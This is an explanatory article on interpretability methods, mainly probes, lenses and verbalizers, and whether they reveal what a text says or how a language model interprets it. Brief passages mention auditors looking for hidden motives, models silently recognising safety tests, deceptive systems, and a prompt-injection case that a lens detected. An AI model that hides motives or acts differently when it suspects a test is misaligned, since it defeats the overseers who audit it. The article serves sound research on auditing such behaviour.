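# Do a language model's internal representations show what a text says or how the model interprets it?

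## What is the difference between what a text says and what a model takes it to be?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds one piece, and repeats. It computes many layers of intermediate numbers between input and output. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Its methods often return something that looks like plain information, such as the label "sarcasm", a score for truthfulness, or a sentence about what the model is doing. The result alone doesn't show whether it describes the text, the model's interpretation of the text, or the reply the model is about to give, and sometimes it includes material added by the method.

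### How a language model computes

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, set out the standard design. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If *h*(*l*) is that vector as it enters layer *l*, the layer does this:

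*h*(*l* + 1) = *h*(*l*) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

Here *a*(*l*) is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and *m*(*l*) is the output of the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. An activation here means the value of the vector for one token at one layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that an activation at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the activation directly into a prediction of the next token, so any interpretation of the text happens in the layers between.

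An attention mask stops each position in the text from drawing on later positions. In "Great, another delay", the activations on "Great" therefore can't reflect the sarcasm unless earlier text has already revealed it. A researcher who wants to know how the model interpreted the remark has to look at activations on "delay" or later words.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a vast body of mostly human writing, which produces a base model. They then train it to answer users in the role of a particular character, typically an AI assistant, which produces a post-trained model. A post-trained model has to both read a user's message and answer it, and its activations may reflect either task.

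### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a labelled property from activations. Its success shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by the texts that activate it or the words it promotes. A lens converts an intermediate activation into a ranked list of words. For example, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, averaged over many contexts. A verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into ordinary prose. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that verbalizers can add plausible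 details that the activations do not support.

Other methods intervene in the model's computation. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a component, or sets it to zero or an average, to see what the model can no longer do. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it chose between pairs of activities. When they added a vector associated with "blissful" to the tokens that named an activity, the model's preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These results show that a direction affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show.

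### Four things that a readout may describe

Here, a readout is whatever a method returns about an activation. If a stranded passenger types "Great, another delay" to an airline's chatbot, a readout from the model's activations could describe any of the following.

| Object of the readout | In the example | A readout that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The string | The tokens themselves, in their order | "contains the word *great*" |
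| The content | There has been a further delay, and the passenger is complaining about it | "complaint about a delay" |
| The construal | What the model takes the message to be, for instance sarcasm, sincere pleasure or the opening of a quarrel | "sarcasm", "hostile customer" |
| The coming output | An apology and an offer to rebook | "sorry" |

The content of a text is what a competent reader could establish without looking at the model. Sarcasm shows that this includes more than the dictionary meanings of the words. *Sarc7* (2025), a sarcasm benchmark, defines sarcasm as the use of remarks that convey the opposite of their literal meaning, and adds that the meaning depends on the speaker's intent, emotional tone and shared context. Anyone who knows that the sender is stuck at an airport can tell that the remark is a complaint. Without that context, a reader couldn't be sure, because a traveller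 running late for the gate might be delighted by another delay.

Literal meaning can also be examined on its own. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a sarcasm detector with a separate component that scores only literal polarity, from −1 to 1, and ignores context, social norms and intention. So a readout of "positive sentiment" on the passenger's message would not prove that the model had missed the sarcasm. The probe might have picked up the literal polarity of "great" while the model correctly represented the message as a complaint elsewhere in its activations.

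The construal is the reading, classification or assessment that the model's later computation relies on. The term doesn't imply that the model has experiences or a mind. A construal may match what the text says or go beyond it. For example, a model might well classify a customer as hostile after three words of sarcasm and choose its tone accordingly, even though those words don't establish that the customer is hostile.

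In ordinary cases, a readout of "frustration" would fit the passenger's words, the model's view of the passenger and perhaps the sympathetic reply, so experimenters need inputs on which these differ to tell them apart. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories in which a character feels a given emotion, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across emotions, which gave them one vector for each of 171 emotion words. They then wrote eight messages in which the user's mood differs from the expected mood of the answer, such as a breezy remark about weeks of chest pain. The vectors' readings at the end of the user's message were nearly unrelated to their readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). The readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional tone of the reply, against 0.59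 for the readings at the end of the user's message. The same vectors therefore reflect something close to the user's state at one token and something close to the coming reply a few tokens later. The separation is only partial, since the earlier readings also correlate with the reply's tone, and eight messages is a small sample.

Another of their tests separates the model's assessment from the speaker's feelings. A user writes cheerfully that the pain is gone after a dose of Tylenol, a common painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 milligrams in one version and 8,000, a life-threatening amount, in the other. With the larger dose, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even on the user's own words, although the user expresses no fear. Sofroniew and colleagues take this to reflect the model's assessment of the situation. They seem right that the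 vector isn't just tracking the speaker's mood. But the difference was most pronounced at the colon just before the reply, when the model was about to give a worried answer, so the test does less to separate the assessment from the coming output.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind make a standard distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure with causal powers. The content is what that state means. In a language model, the vehicle is an activation pattern or a direction among the activations. "Content" here is broader than a text's content in the sense above, so it is safer to call it representational content. The string, the text's content, the construal and the upcoming output are four candidates for the representational content of the same vehicle.

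The field's everyday vocabulary tends to hide this difference. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which researchers use "feature" for something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and others in which they use it for a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout. A sentence like "the sarcasm feature was active" combines a measurement, that a certain direction had a high value, with a hypothesis, that this direction stands for sarcasm. The hypothesis could be wrong even when the measurement is perfect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) raise the underlying question of what makes a state represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things.

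### Holding the passage fixed

An experiment can test how far a readout depends on interpretation. Let *x* be a passage, *c* the text that comes before it, and *R*(*x*, *c*) the readout at a chosen layer on the tokens of *x*. The experiment keeps *x* identical, replaces *c* with another context *c*′, and compares *R*(*x*, *c*) with *R*(*x*, *c*′). The context has to come first because the attention mask prevents the tokens of *x* from attending to anything after them. Testing the effect of a later instruction therefore requires a readout at a later token.

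A readout shows neutral uptake if it changes with the content of *x* but stays the same when only the reader's role, purpose or attitude changes. For the passenger's message, the model might be cast as a customer-service agent, a linguist who collects idioms, or a translator. A readout shows interpretive framing if it presents *x* under a classification, assessment or point of view that the content does not determine. If "hostile customer" appears when the model is the agent but not when it is the linguist, that is a fairly clear case of framing. Any change of context will shift the readout a little, so a sensible test of whether it "stays the same" is to compare the shift with those caused by an irrelevant edit, such as an extra blank line, and by a real change of content.

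In one such experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user says that things in a ten-year marriage have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and then, in identical words, announces a big anniversary party. On the shared words, the early layers showed almost no difference between the versions. In the late layers, the "happy" vector was more active after "good", most of all at "throwing", the verb that introduces the party, and a smaller gap persisted through the rest of the sentence. So later layers carry earlier context into words that have not changed. But "hard" and "good" report different facts about the marriage, and a human reader would also see the party differently because of them, so this result should not be called interpretive framing.

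### Why invariance settles nothing by itself

It is tempting to treat a stable readout as neutral and a shifting one as framed. Neither inference holds.

A readout can stay the same across contexts without showing what the text says. A readout from the first layer will barely change with context because the model has done hardly any processing there. A fixed bias is just as stable. For example, a model might class every message containing the word "poison" as a threat, whether it comes from a toxicologist or from someone doing a crossword. Its "threat" readout would be the same in every context but would still go beyond what the messages say. To detect the first problem, an experimenter has to change the content while keeping the context fixed, and check that the readout changes with the content. Detecting the second requires comparing the readout with what competent readers find in the passage.

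A readout of content can also change because the context changes what the text means. "She refused to sign it" means one thing after a sentence about a patient and a consent form, and another after a sentence about a minister and a treaty, so the readout should differ between the two. A frame, by contrast, is a feature of wording, format, role or surrounding text that changes how the content comes across without changing the stated facts. Only variation across frames counts as evidence of interpretive framing.

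A prompt that declares "opposite day" shows how hard the line can be to draw. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3, a Google model, to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They took the activations at the answer word itself and summed up the result in a margin:

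margin = Σ [φ(*q*, factual answer) − φ(*q*, non-factual answer)]

where φ is the probe's score and the sum runs over the questions *q*. A positive margin means that the probe ranks the factual answers higher. With no other text in the context, it did so cleanly on questions that it had not seen in training. After a short exchange in which the user announced opposite day and the model gave two reversed answers, the margin turned negative.

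The convention for answering had changed, so that "yes" conveyed what "no" normally conveys, but the facts about sound and vacuums had not. The probe should flip if it tracked the truth of what an answer conveys, but not if it tracked the literal truth of the question and answer taken together. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that it tracked something closer to the behaviour that the model treats as correct, which in ordinary conversation coincides with the facts because post-training encourages factual answers. The flip fits more than one of these accounts, and we can't tell which is right from the probe's name, "factuality".

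To test roughly whether a context changes a passage's meaning or only its presentation, one can ask competent readers, rather than the model, what the passage states in each context. If their answers differ between contexts, the context has changed the content. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as a note that the passage comes from a satirical website. The note seems to be a label separate from the text, but it affects how readers should interpret every sentence.

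### What is at stake for an auditor

Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, observe that the main users of verbalizers are currently expert auditors, who look for hidden motives in a model or for signs that it has recognised a safety test without saying so. Such an auditor may want to know whether a model judged a message dangerous to answer. Suppose a user writes that a neighbour keeps threatening to burn the house down and asks what to do, and the readout is "danger". The readout could reflect the topic of the message or the model's judgement that answering it would be dangerous. An auditor who mistakes the topic for the model's judgement will credit the model with vigilance it may lack, or fault it for helping with a request it had supposedly flagged.

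The J-lens paper reports a real case with the same structure. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed suspicious search results, the lens produced words for a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack a model with commands planted in the material it reads. The paper presents this as an assessment the model had formed. But if the results did contain planted commands, a competent reader could have found them too, and the same words would correctly describe the content.

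The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. A state that responds both to dangerous messages and to messages about danger could represent the first, the second, or "either of the two", and correlation with the inputs cannot decide which. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) looks for an answer in theories based on how later parts of the system use the state. An auditor could test this by ablating the "danger" direction. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests but can still correctly identify which messages mention arson, the direction was probably used for a judgement about danger. If the model can no longer tell what the messages are about, the direction was carrying information about their content.

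A system can stand in different relations to the same proposition. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire. A readout of "house on fire" could come from a model that has accepted a report, one that is quoting it, or one that is planning to start the fire. Williams and colleagues consider it an important and under-investigated question whether, and how, the mechanisms of advanced AI systems implement such distinctions.

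## Why does finding a property in the activations not show that the model holds it?

A probe may be able to predict from a model's activations whether a message is sarcastic even if the model has not detected the sarcasm. The model computes those activations from the message, so they can carry the same evidence of sarcasm that a reader would find in the text. The probe may have learned to detect the sarcasm itself, using the activations as an encoded copy of the message.

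### The information argument

Let *X* be the input text, *R* the activations and *T* some property of the text. The mutual information between *T* and *R* is the number of bits by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains once the activations are known. Since the model computes *R* from *X* alone, it follows that

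*I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *X*)

A model's activations can't contain more information than the input text, because anyone who has the text could run the model and obtain the activations. This follows from the data processing inequality.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, an early language model. They showed that the two sides are equal if no two sentences produce the same activations, which they consider a mild assumption. In that case, the activations determine the sentence, so they contain all the information in it. An ideal probe could in effect reconstruct the text and work out the answer from it. For example, it could determine whether the number of letters in a message is prime, even though a chatbot almost certainly never computes this.

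Researchers can't measure *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy, its average prediction error in bits, gives an upper limit. Suppose that half the messages in a collection are sarcastic, so that *H*(*T*) is 1 bit, and that a message's text always determines whether it is sarcastic. If a probe's cross-entropy is 0.2 bits, the activations hold at least 0.8 bits of information about sarcasm. A better probe would give a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. In terms of information, they see no difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task. On their account, we can learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

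The argument also applies to how the model interprets the text. With fixed weights, the text and its context determine the activations, and therefore any interpretation the later layers rely on. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict that interpretation from the text by simulating the model. The observer could also recover what the text says from the activations, even when the model had misread it. Measuring how much information the activations carry therefore can't distinguish what the text says from how the model interprets it. A test that distinguishes them has to restrict what the observer can do or examine what the model does with the information.

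### Ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may make a property easier to extract without adding any information about it, just as decoding a letter makes it easier to read without adding to its message. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this ease. In its setup, Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress the labels, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so her message must convey it and correct its errors. The message's total length therefore reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

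How easily a probe can extract a property matters because the model's later layers also have limited means of extracting it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats probes as stand-ins for the ways those layers could decode the property. Only plausible stand-ins should count, and Harding suggests linear probes and the smallest probe that can decode the property. Even then, probing gives evidence only about how easily the property can be extracted, and only with the right controls. Showing that the model uses the property requires other evidence.

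### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. Their control task keeps the words and the set of possible labels but makes the labels meaningless. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "love" gets tag 17, it has that tag both in "love is blind", where it is a noun, and in "they love jazz", where it is a verb. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

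Hewitt and Liang compared several probes on activations from the first layer of ELMo, another early language model:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the large one can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to access there.

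*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That is too strong if "encodes" means more than "makes easy to extract". High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe merely memorised words, but the property may still be one that any reader could find in the text. Selectivity can also fail as a test of memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that casts the labelling task as a prompt, without a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although people learn words largely by memorising them.

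A useful control has to target the shortcut that a particular probe could use, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would succeed when patched into another run of the model. Early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A probe for "hostile customer" could most obviously rely on rude vocabulary, so a comparable control would shuffle the labels among messages that contain the same rude words.

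### Baselines that use only the text

Another check is to train a second probe on only the words of the text, or only the first-layer embeddings, where the model has done almost no interpretation yet. If this probe does as well as one trained on a later layer, the result gives no reason to think the model has interpreted the text.

Pimentel and colleagues define the gain over such a baseline as

gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*))

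where *c* replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, and so removes the context. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits, and one on fixed word vectors left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits or 4.4% of the total. BERT beat the word vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words it beat them in all eleven, but by at most 12%. The true gain can't be negative, yet some estimates were, such as −0.13 bits for Turkish parts of speech, because the probes had limited training data. So a failure to beat the baseline doesn't prove that context contributed nothing.

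Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can also hide what the activations contribute. Suppose a probe given only word identity labels 80 of 100 cases correctly, and a probe given a late layer's activations also labels 80 correctly, including the 20 that the first probe misses. The difference between the scores is zero. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead measures the usable information that activations add to a baseline. In this example, a probe given both word identity and the activations could label all 100 cases correctly, and the 20 extra cases would count as the activations' contribution.

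If a late layer predicts a property better than the embeddings do, the model has combined words with their context, but perhaps only to represent what the text says. To provide evidence about the model's own interpretation, the readout has to be compared with a baseline that can competently read the whole text, such as a different language model. If the other model predicts the readout equally well, the readout provides no evidence of privileged information, meaning information about the model that its activations reveal but its input text does not. That result still would not show that the readout describes what the text says, because two models with similar training may well misread the same texts.

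### When the text predicts a model's "self-knowledge"

Baselines of this kind have weakened some claims about introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which language models appeared to report on their own internal states. In one experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a model that had learned that Paris is the capital of France and gave it evidence that the capital is Rome. They measured from the activations how strongly the model represented each answer and sorted the measurements into three groups. They then gave the model 30 solved examples and asked it to predict which group a measurement belonged to. They interpreted successful predictions as a sign that the model could introspect on its beliefs.

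Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the same groups from the first-layer embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The probes received no other part of the prompt, so they had no sign of any contradiction.

| Source of the prediction | Llama 3 70B, known answer | Llama 3 70B, contrary answer | Gemma 3 27B, known answer | Gemma 3 27B, contrary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
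| The model, from examples in its prompt | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on the subject and the contrary answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the known and the contrary answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The probes matched or beat the models throughout. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes relied on something as simple as how common the names are. Their success shows that the task didn't require the models to have access to their own states, even though the experimenters had derived every label from the activations. The comparison can't show that the models lacked such access, because the probes learned from up to 450 examples and the models from 30.

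Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and predicted where its activations fell along a chosen direction. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the direction, which broke its connection with the meaning of the text. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common answer. A model that could inspect its activations might still have predicted where they fell along the new direction, since that is just as much a fact about the activations. The ethical content of the sentences explains the original success better than inspection of the activations does.

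### Removing a property

Ablation can show whether a model uses a property, but only if the researcher knows what change in behaviour to expect. Harding discusses a sentence with a missing verb, "The man with the children ___ at us", for which BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". One explanation is that the model represents whether each noun is singular or plural. If an edit removes that information, a model that was almost certain to choose "is" over "are" in a similar sentence should become unsure between the two. If it switches to "was", its performance may get worse, but that is no evidence that it used information about number.

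The edit must also leave other properties alone. Let *h* be an activation and *a*(*h*) the edited version, with *g*(*Z*) a probe for the target property *Z* and *g*(*Y*) a probe for some other property *Y*. Harding requires that

- *H*[*g*(*Z*) on *a*(*h*)] > *H*[*g*(*Z*) on *h*], so that probes for *Z* become less certain, and
- *D*[*g*(*Y*) on *h*, *g*(*Y*) on *a*(*h*)] ≈ 0, so that predictions about *Y* barely change.

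*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The first condition should hold for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers, and the second for every other property. No experiment can test every such probe and property, so Harding proposes training several probes and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. Elazar and colleagues, for example, compared removing a chosen subspace with removing a random one of equal dimension.

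### Conditions for representation and standards for belief

Harding offers three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, each with a test:

- **Information.** The activations bear information about the property. A successful probe shows this.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task. Removing it should degrade the output in the way one would expect.
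- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. Where they are, correcting them should improve the output.

The third condition is needed because, on some accounts of information, a state cannot carry false information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Harding illustrates an error with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose that BERT judges it ungrammatical and a researcher thinks this is because the model took "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher shifts the activation towards "noun", leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability.

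In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four standards for calling a representation a belief, each a matter of degree. Accuracy means being mostly right on questions whose answers the model can be expected to know. Coherence means being logically consistent and giving the same verdict on paraphrases, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity means that the same decoding works across topics. Use means that the representation guides the output as a belief would.

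A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model holds a property. In their earlier tests, truth probes that scored above 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences. Accuracy is even less helpful for separating how the model interprets a text from what the text says, because the two coincide whenever the model reads correctly. Whether the model uses the property is more relevant, but this is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because truthful and deceptive systems both benefit from true beliefs but produce different outputs with them.

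Researchers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs among the conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes, since anything that represents truth could assign a claim the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. This limits what an auditor can conclude, because a direction that a model uses to classify messages may play no part when it drafts replies. But these objections concern how to define representation, and they don't make errors less useful as evidence about what a readout follows.

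### The misreading test

Misreadings are the clearest test available of whether a readout reflects what a text says or how the model interprets it. When a model misreads a text, a readout of the model's interpretation should match the mistake, while a readout of the content should still match the text.

Suppose that a restaurant uses a model to file reviews as praise or complaints. One guest writes, "Not once in six visits did the staff fail to greet us." That is praise, but the model files it as a complaint. Another writes, "This is the last place I'd go for good food and a friendly welcome", and the model files this complaint as praise. The predictions are as follows:

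| | The model takes it as praise | The model takes it as a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| **The review is praise** | Content readout: praise. Construal readout: praise. | Content readout: praise. Construal readout: complaint. |
| **The review is a complaint** | Content readout: complaint. Construal readout: praise. | Content readout: complaint. Construal readout: complaint. |

Suppose the model misfiles 50 of 1,000 reviews, and two probes each agree with the human labels on 950. The first probe is wrong on exactly the 50 reviews that the model misfiled. The second is right on 47 of those 50, and most of its errors are on reviews that the model filed correctly. Both probes are 95% accurate, but the first matches the model's interpretation, while the second matches the text more closely than the model does on the misfiled reviews. To keep the test fair, the researcher should train both probes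 on reviews that the model files correctly, because training on misfiled reviews with human labels would teach a probe to correct the model's mistakes.

A probe that matches the model's mistake may still not be reading the model's construal. The negative words "not" and "fail" probably caused the misfiling, and a probe that only detected negative wording would also return "complaint". The researcher can check for this with similarly worded praise that the model files correctly, which a wording detector should misclassify and a probe that reads the construal should not. The probe may also be detecting the answer the model is about to give. To rule this out, the researcher can put the filing instructions after the review and apply the probe to the review itself, since the attention mask keeps later instructions from affecting those activations.

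A sufficiently strong probe will find what a text says even if the model never worked it out. So when a probe's output matches the text rather than the model's interpretation, the result is evidence about the model only if the probe is simple and a probe on first-layer embeddings fails. In that case, the correct reading was easy to extract from the activations, but the model's later computation didn't rely on it.

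### How the test can fail

The researcher has to identify the misreading without using the probe. If the only evidence that the model misread the review is that the probe returned "complaint", the probe can't fail the test. Human readers can establish what the review says, and the model's answers in separate runs can show how it interpreted the review, for example when asked for a summary or whether the staff greeted the guest. A filing error alone is weak evidence of a misreading, because the model might have understood the review and mixed up the categories. Capable models also rarely misread plain texts, so the test tends to rely on unusual ones, and the results may not apply to ordinary messages.

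Interventions can also mislead, because an edit can push activations into a state that no real text produces, and the model may then behave in ways that it normally doesn't. If adding a large "praise" vector makes the model file the review correctly, this shows that the vector can change the answer, but not that a lack of "praise" in the activations caused the original mistake. Small edits reduce the risk, as does comparing the results with those of random edits of the same size.

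The effect of an intervention may also be broader than its label suggests. Singh and colleagues examined Lindsey's test, in which a researcher steers a model with a concept's vector and asks whether it detects an injected thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, like the Claude models that Lindsey tested, reported many injections and raised few false alarms on ordinary trials. Singh and colleagues then added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported an injection on these trials too, and neither could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart when given a separate option for each. Their reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that this test can't show that the models introspect, but not that the models are unable to.

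A successful correction in the restaurant case raises a similar doubt, because the edit might have made the model more positive about everything instead of repairing its reading of the sentence. If the edit repaired the reading, the model should also change its answer about whether the staff greeted the guest, but not its answers about the food, which the review never mentions.

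## When a second model describes the activations, whose interpretation does it give?

A verbalizer may bring up things that nobody thought to test for, because it can return anything that fits in a few sentences, while a probe can only return labels that a researcher chose in advance. But a verbalizer is also a language model, and its description may draw on its own training as well as the activations. Suppose the target model reads a customer's complaint, and a verbalizer given the target model's activations describes the customer as hostile. The target model may have interpreted the customer as hostile. The hostility may also be obvious from the text, or the verbalizer may have added it because it associates complaints with hostility.

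### Patching and question answering

The simplest verbalizers need no training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE. A researcher runs the target model on a text and copies the activation of one token, usually the last, at some layer. The researcher then gives the verbalizer a prompt such as "The company which developed x" and puts the copied activation in the position of x. The verbalizer continues the prompt as if x were a word with the activation's meaning. If the text was about the DualShock, a game controller, the continuation should be "Sony". If the verbalizer is not a copy of the target model, the researcher first has to fit a mapping from the target's activations to the verbalizer's.

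LatentQA tuning trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The verbalizer receives one layer's activations for every token in a text and learns from examples whose answers are known from instructions in the text. For example, a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) might tell the assistant to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer then has to describe the assistant's tone.

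Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training. Their oracles also answered yes/no questions, such as whether a review is positive, and predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations they received. The training set had about a million examples. An oracle takes in an activation *v* from the target by adding it to its own activation *h* at a placeholder, just after its second layer:

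*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so activations from different layers enter with the same strength.

A verbalizer can do well on much of this training by recovering what the text says. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the LatentQA examples, whose questions concern details of the user's prompt rather than the model's reasoning. They add that some of the answers may not be in the activations, and training on those would teach the verbalizer to guess. For their own training set, they had another model split a chain of reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first.

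### Natural language autoencoders

Tuned verbalizers need examples whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and a reconstructor tries to turn *z* back into *h*. The training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

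*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. Nothing in this objective requires a description to be true, or even readable.

Both models start as copies of the target, but an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense when given an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text, each cut off at a random point. They first trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the passage's last token. The verbalizer therefore starts by learning to reproduce summaries of the text, written by a model that had no access to the activations.

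### What a good reconstruction certifies

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

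A high FVE means that the description gives this particular reconstructor enough information to rebuild most of the activation, but the description could still be false. If a verbalizer always wrote "greyhounds" for texts about bread, the reconstructor could learn to treat the word as a sign of bread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information depends little on exact wording. These checks don't rule out a consistent error like "greyhounds" for bread, which would also survive translation.

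A true description with a high FVE might also contain only what the text says. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's own early layers, so a verbatim copy of the input would help it reconstruct the activations very well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote the context verbatim. Descriptions in their setup couldn't copy the whole context, because they had to stay under 500 tokens and the contexts were longer, but a summary of the content could still make much of the reconstruction possible. Variance also doesn't measure importance, so the 20% to 40% that the reconstruction misses could include the direction that determines how the model responds.

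### Answers without the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers need the activations to do well on the usual benchmarks. They used six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the company behind a product. A verbalizer might receive activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and have to name the currency. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question but gave it the text instead of the activations.

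| Method | Llama 3, average accuracy | Ministral, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned verbalizer (LatentQA) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

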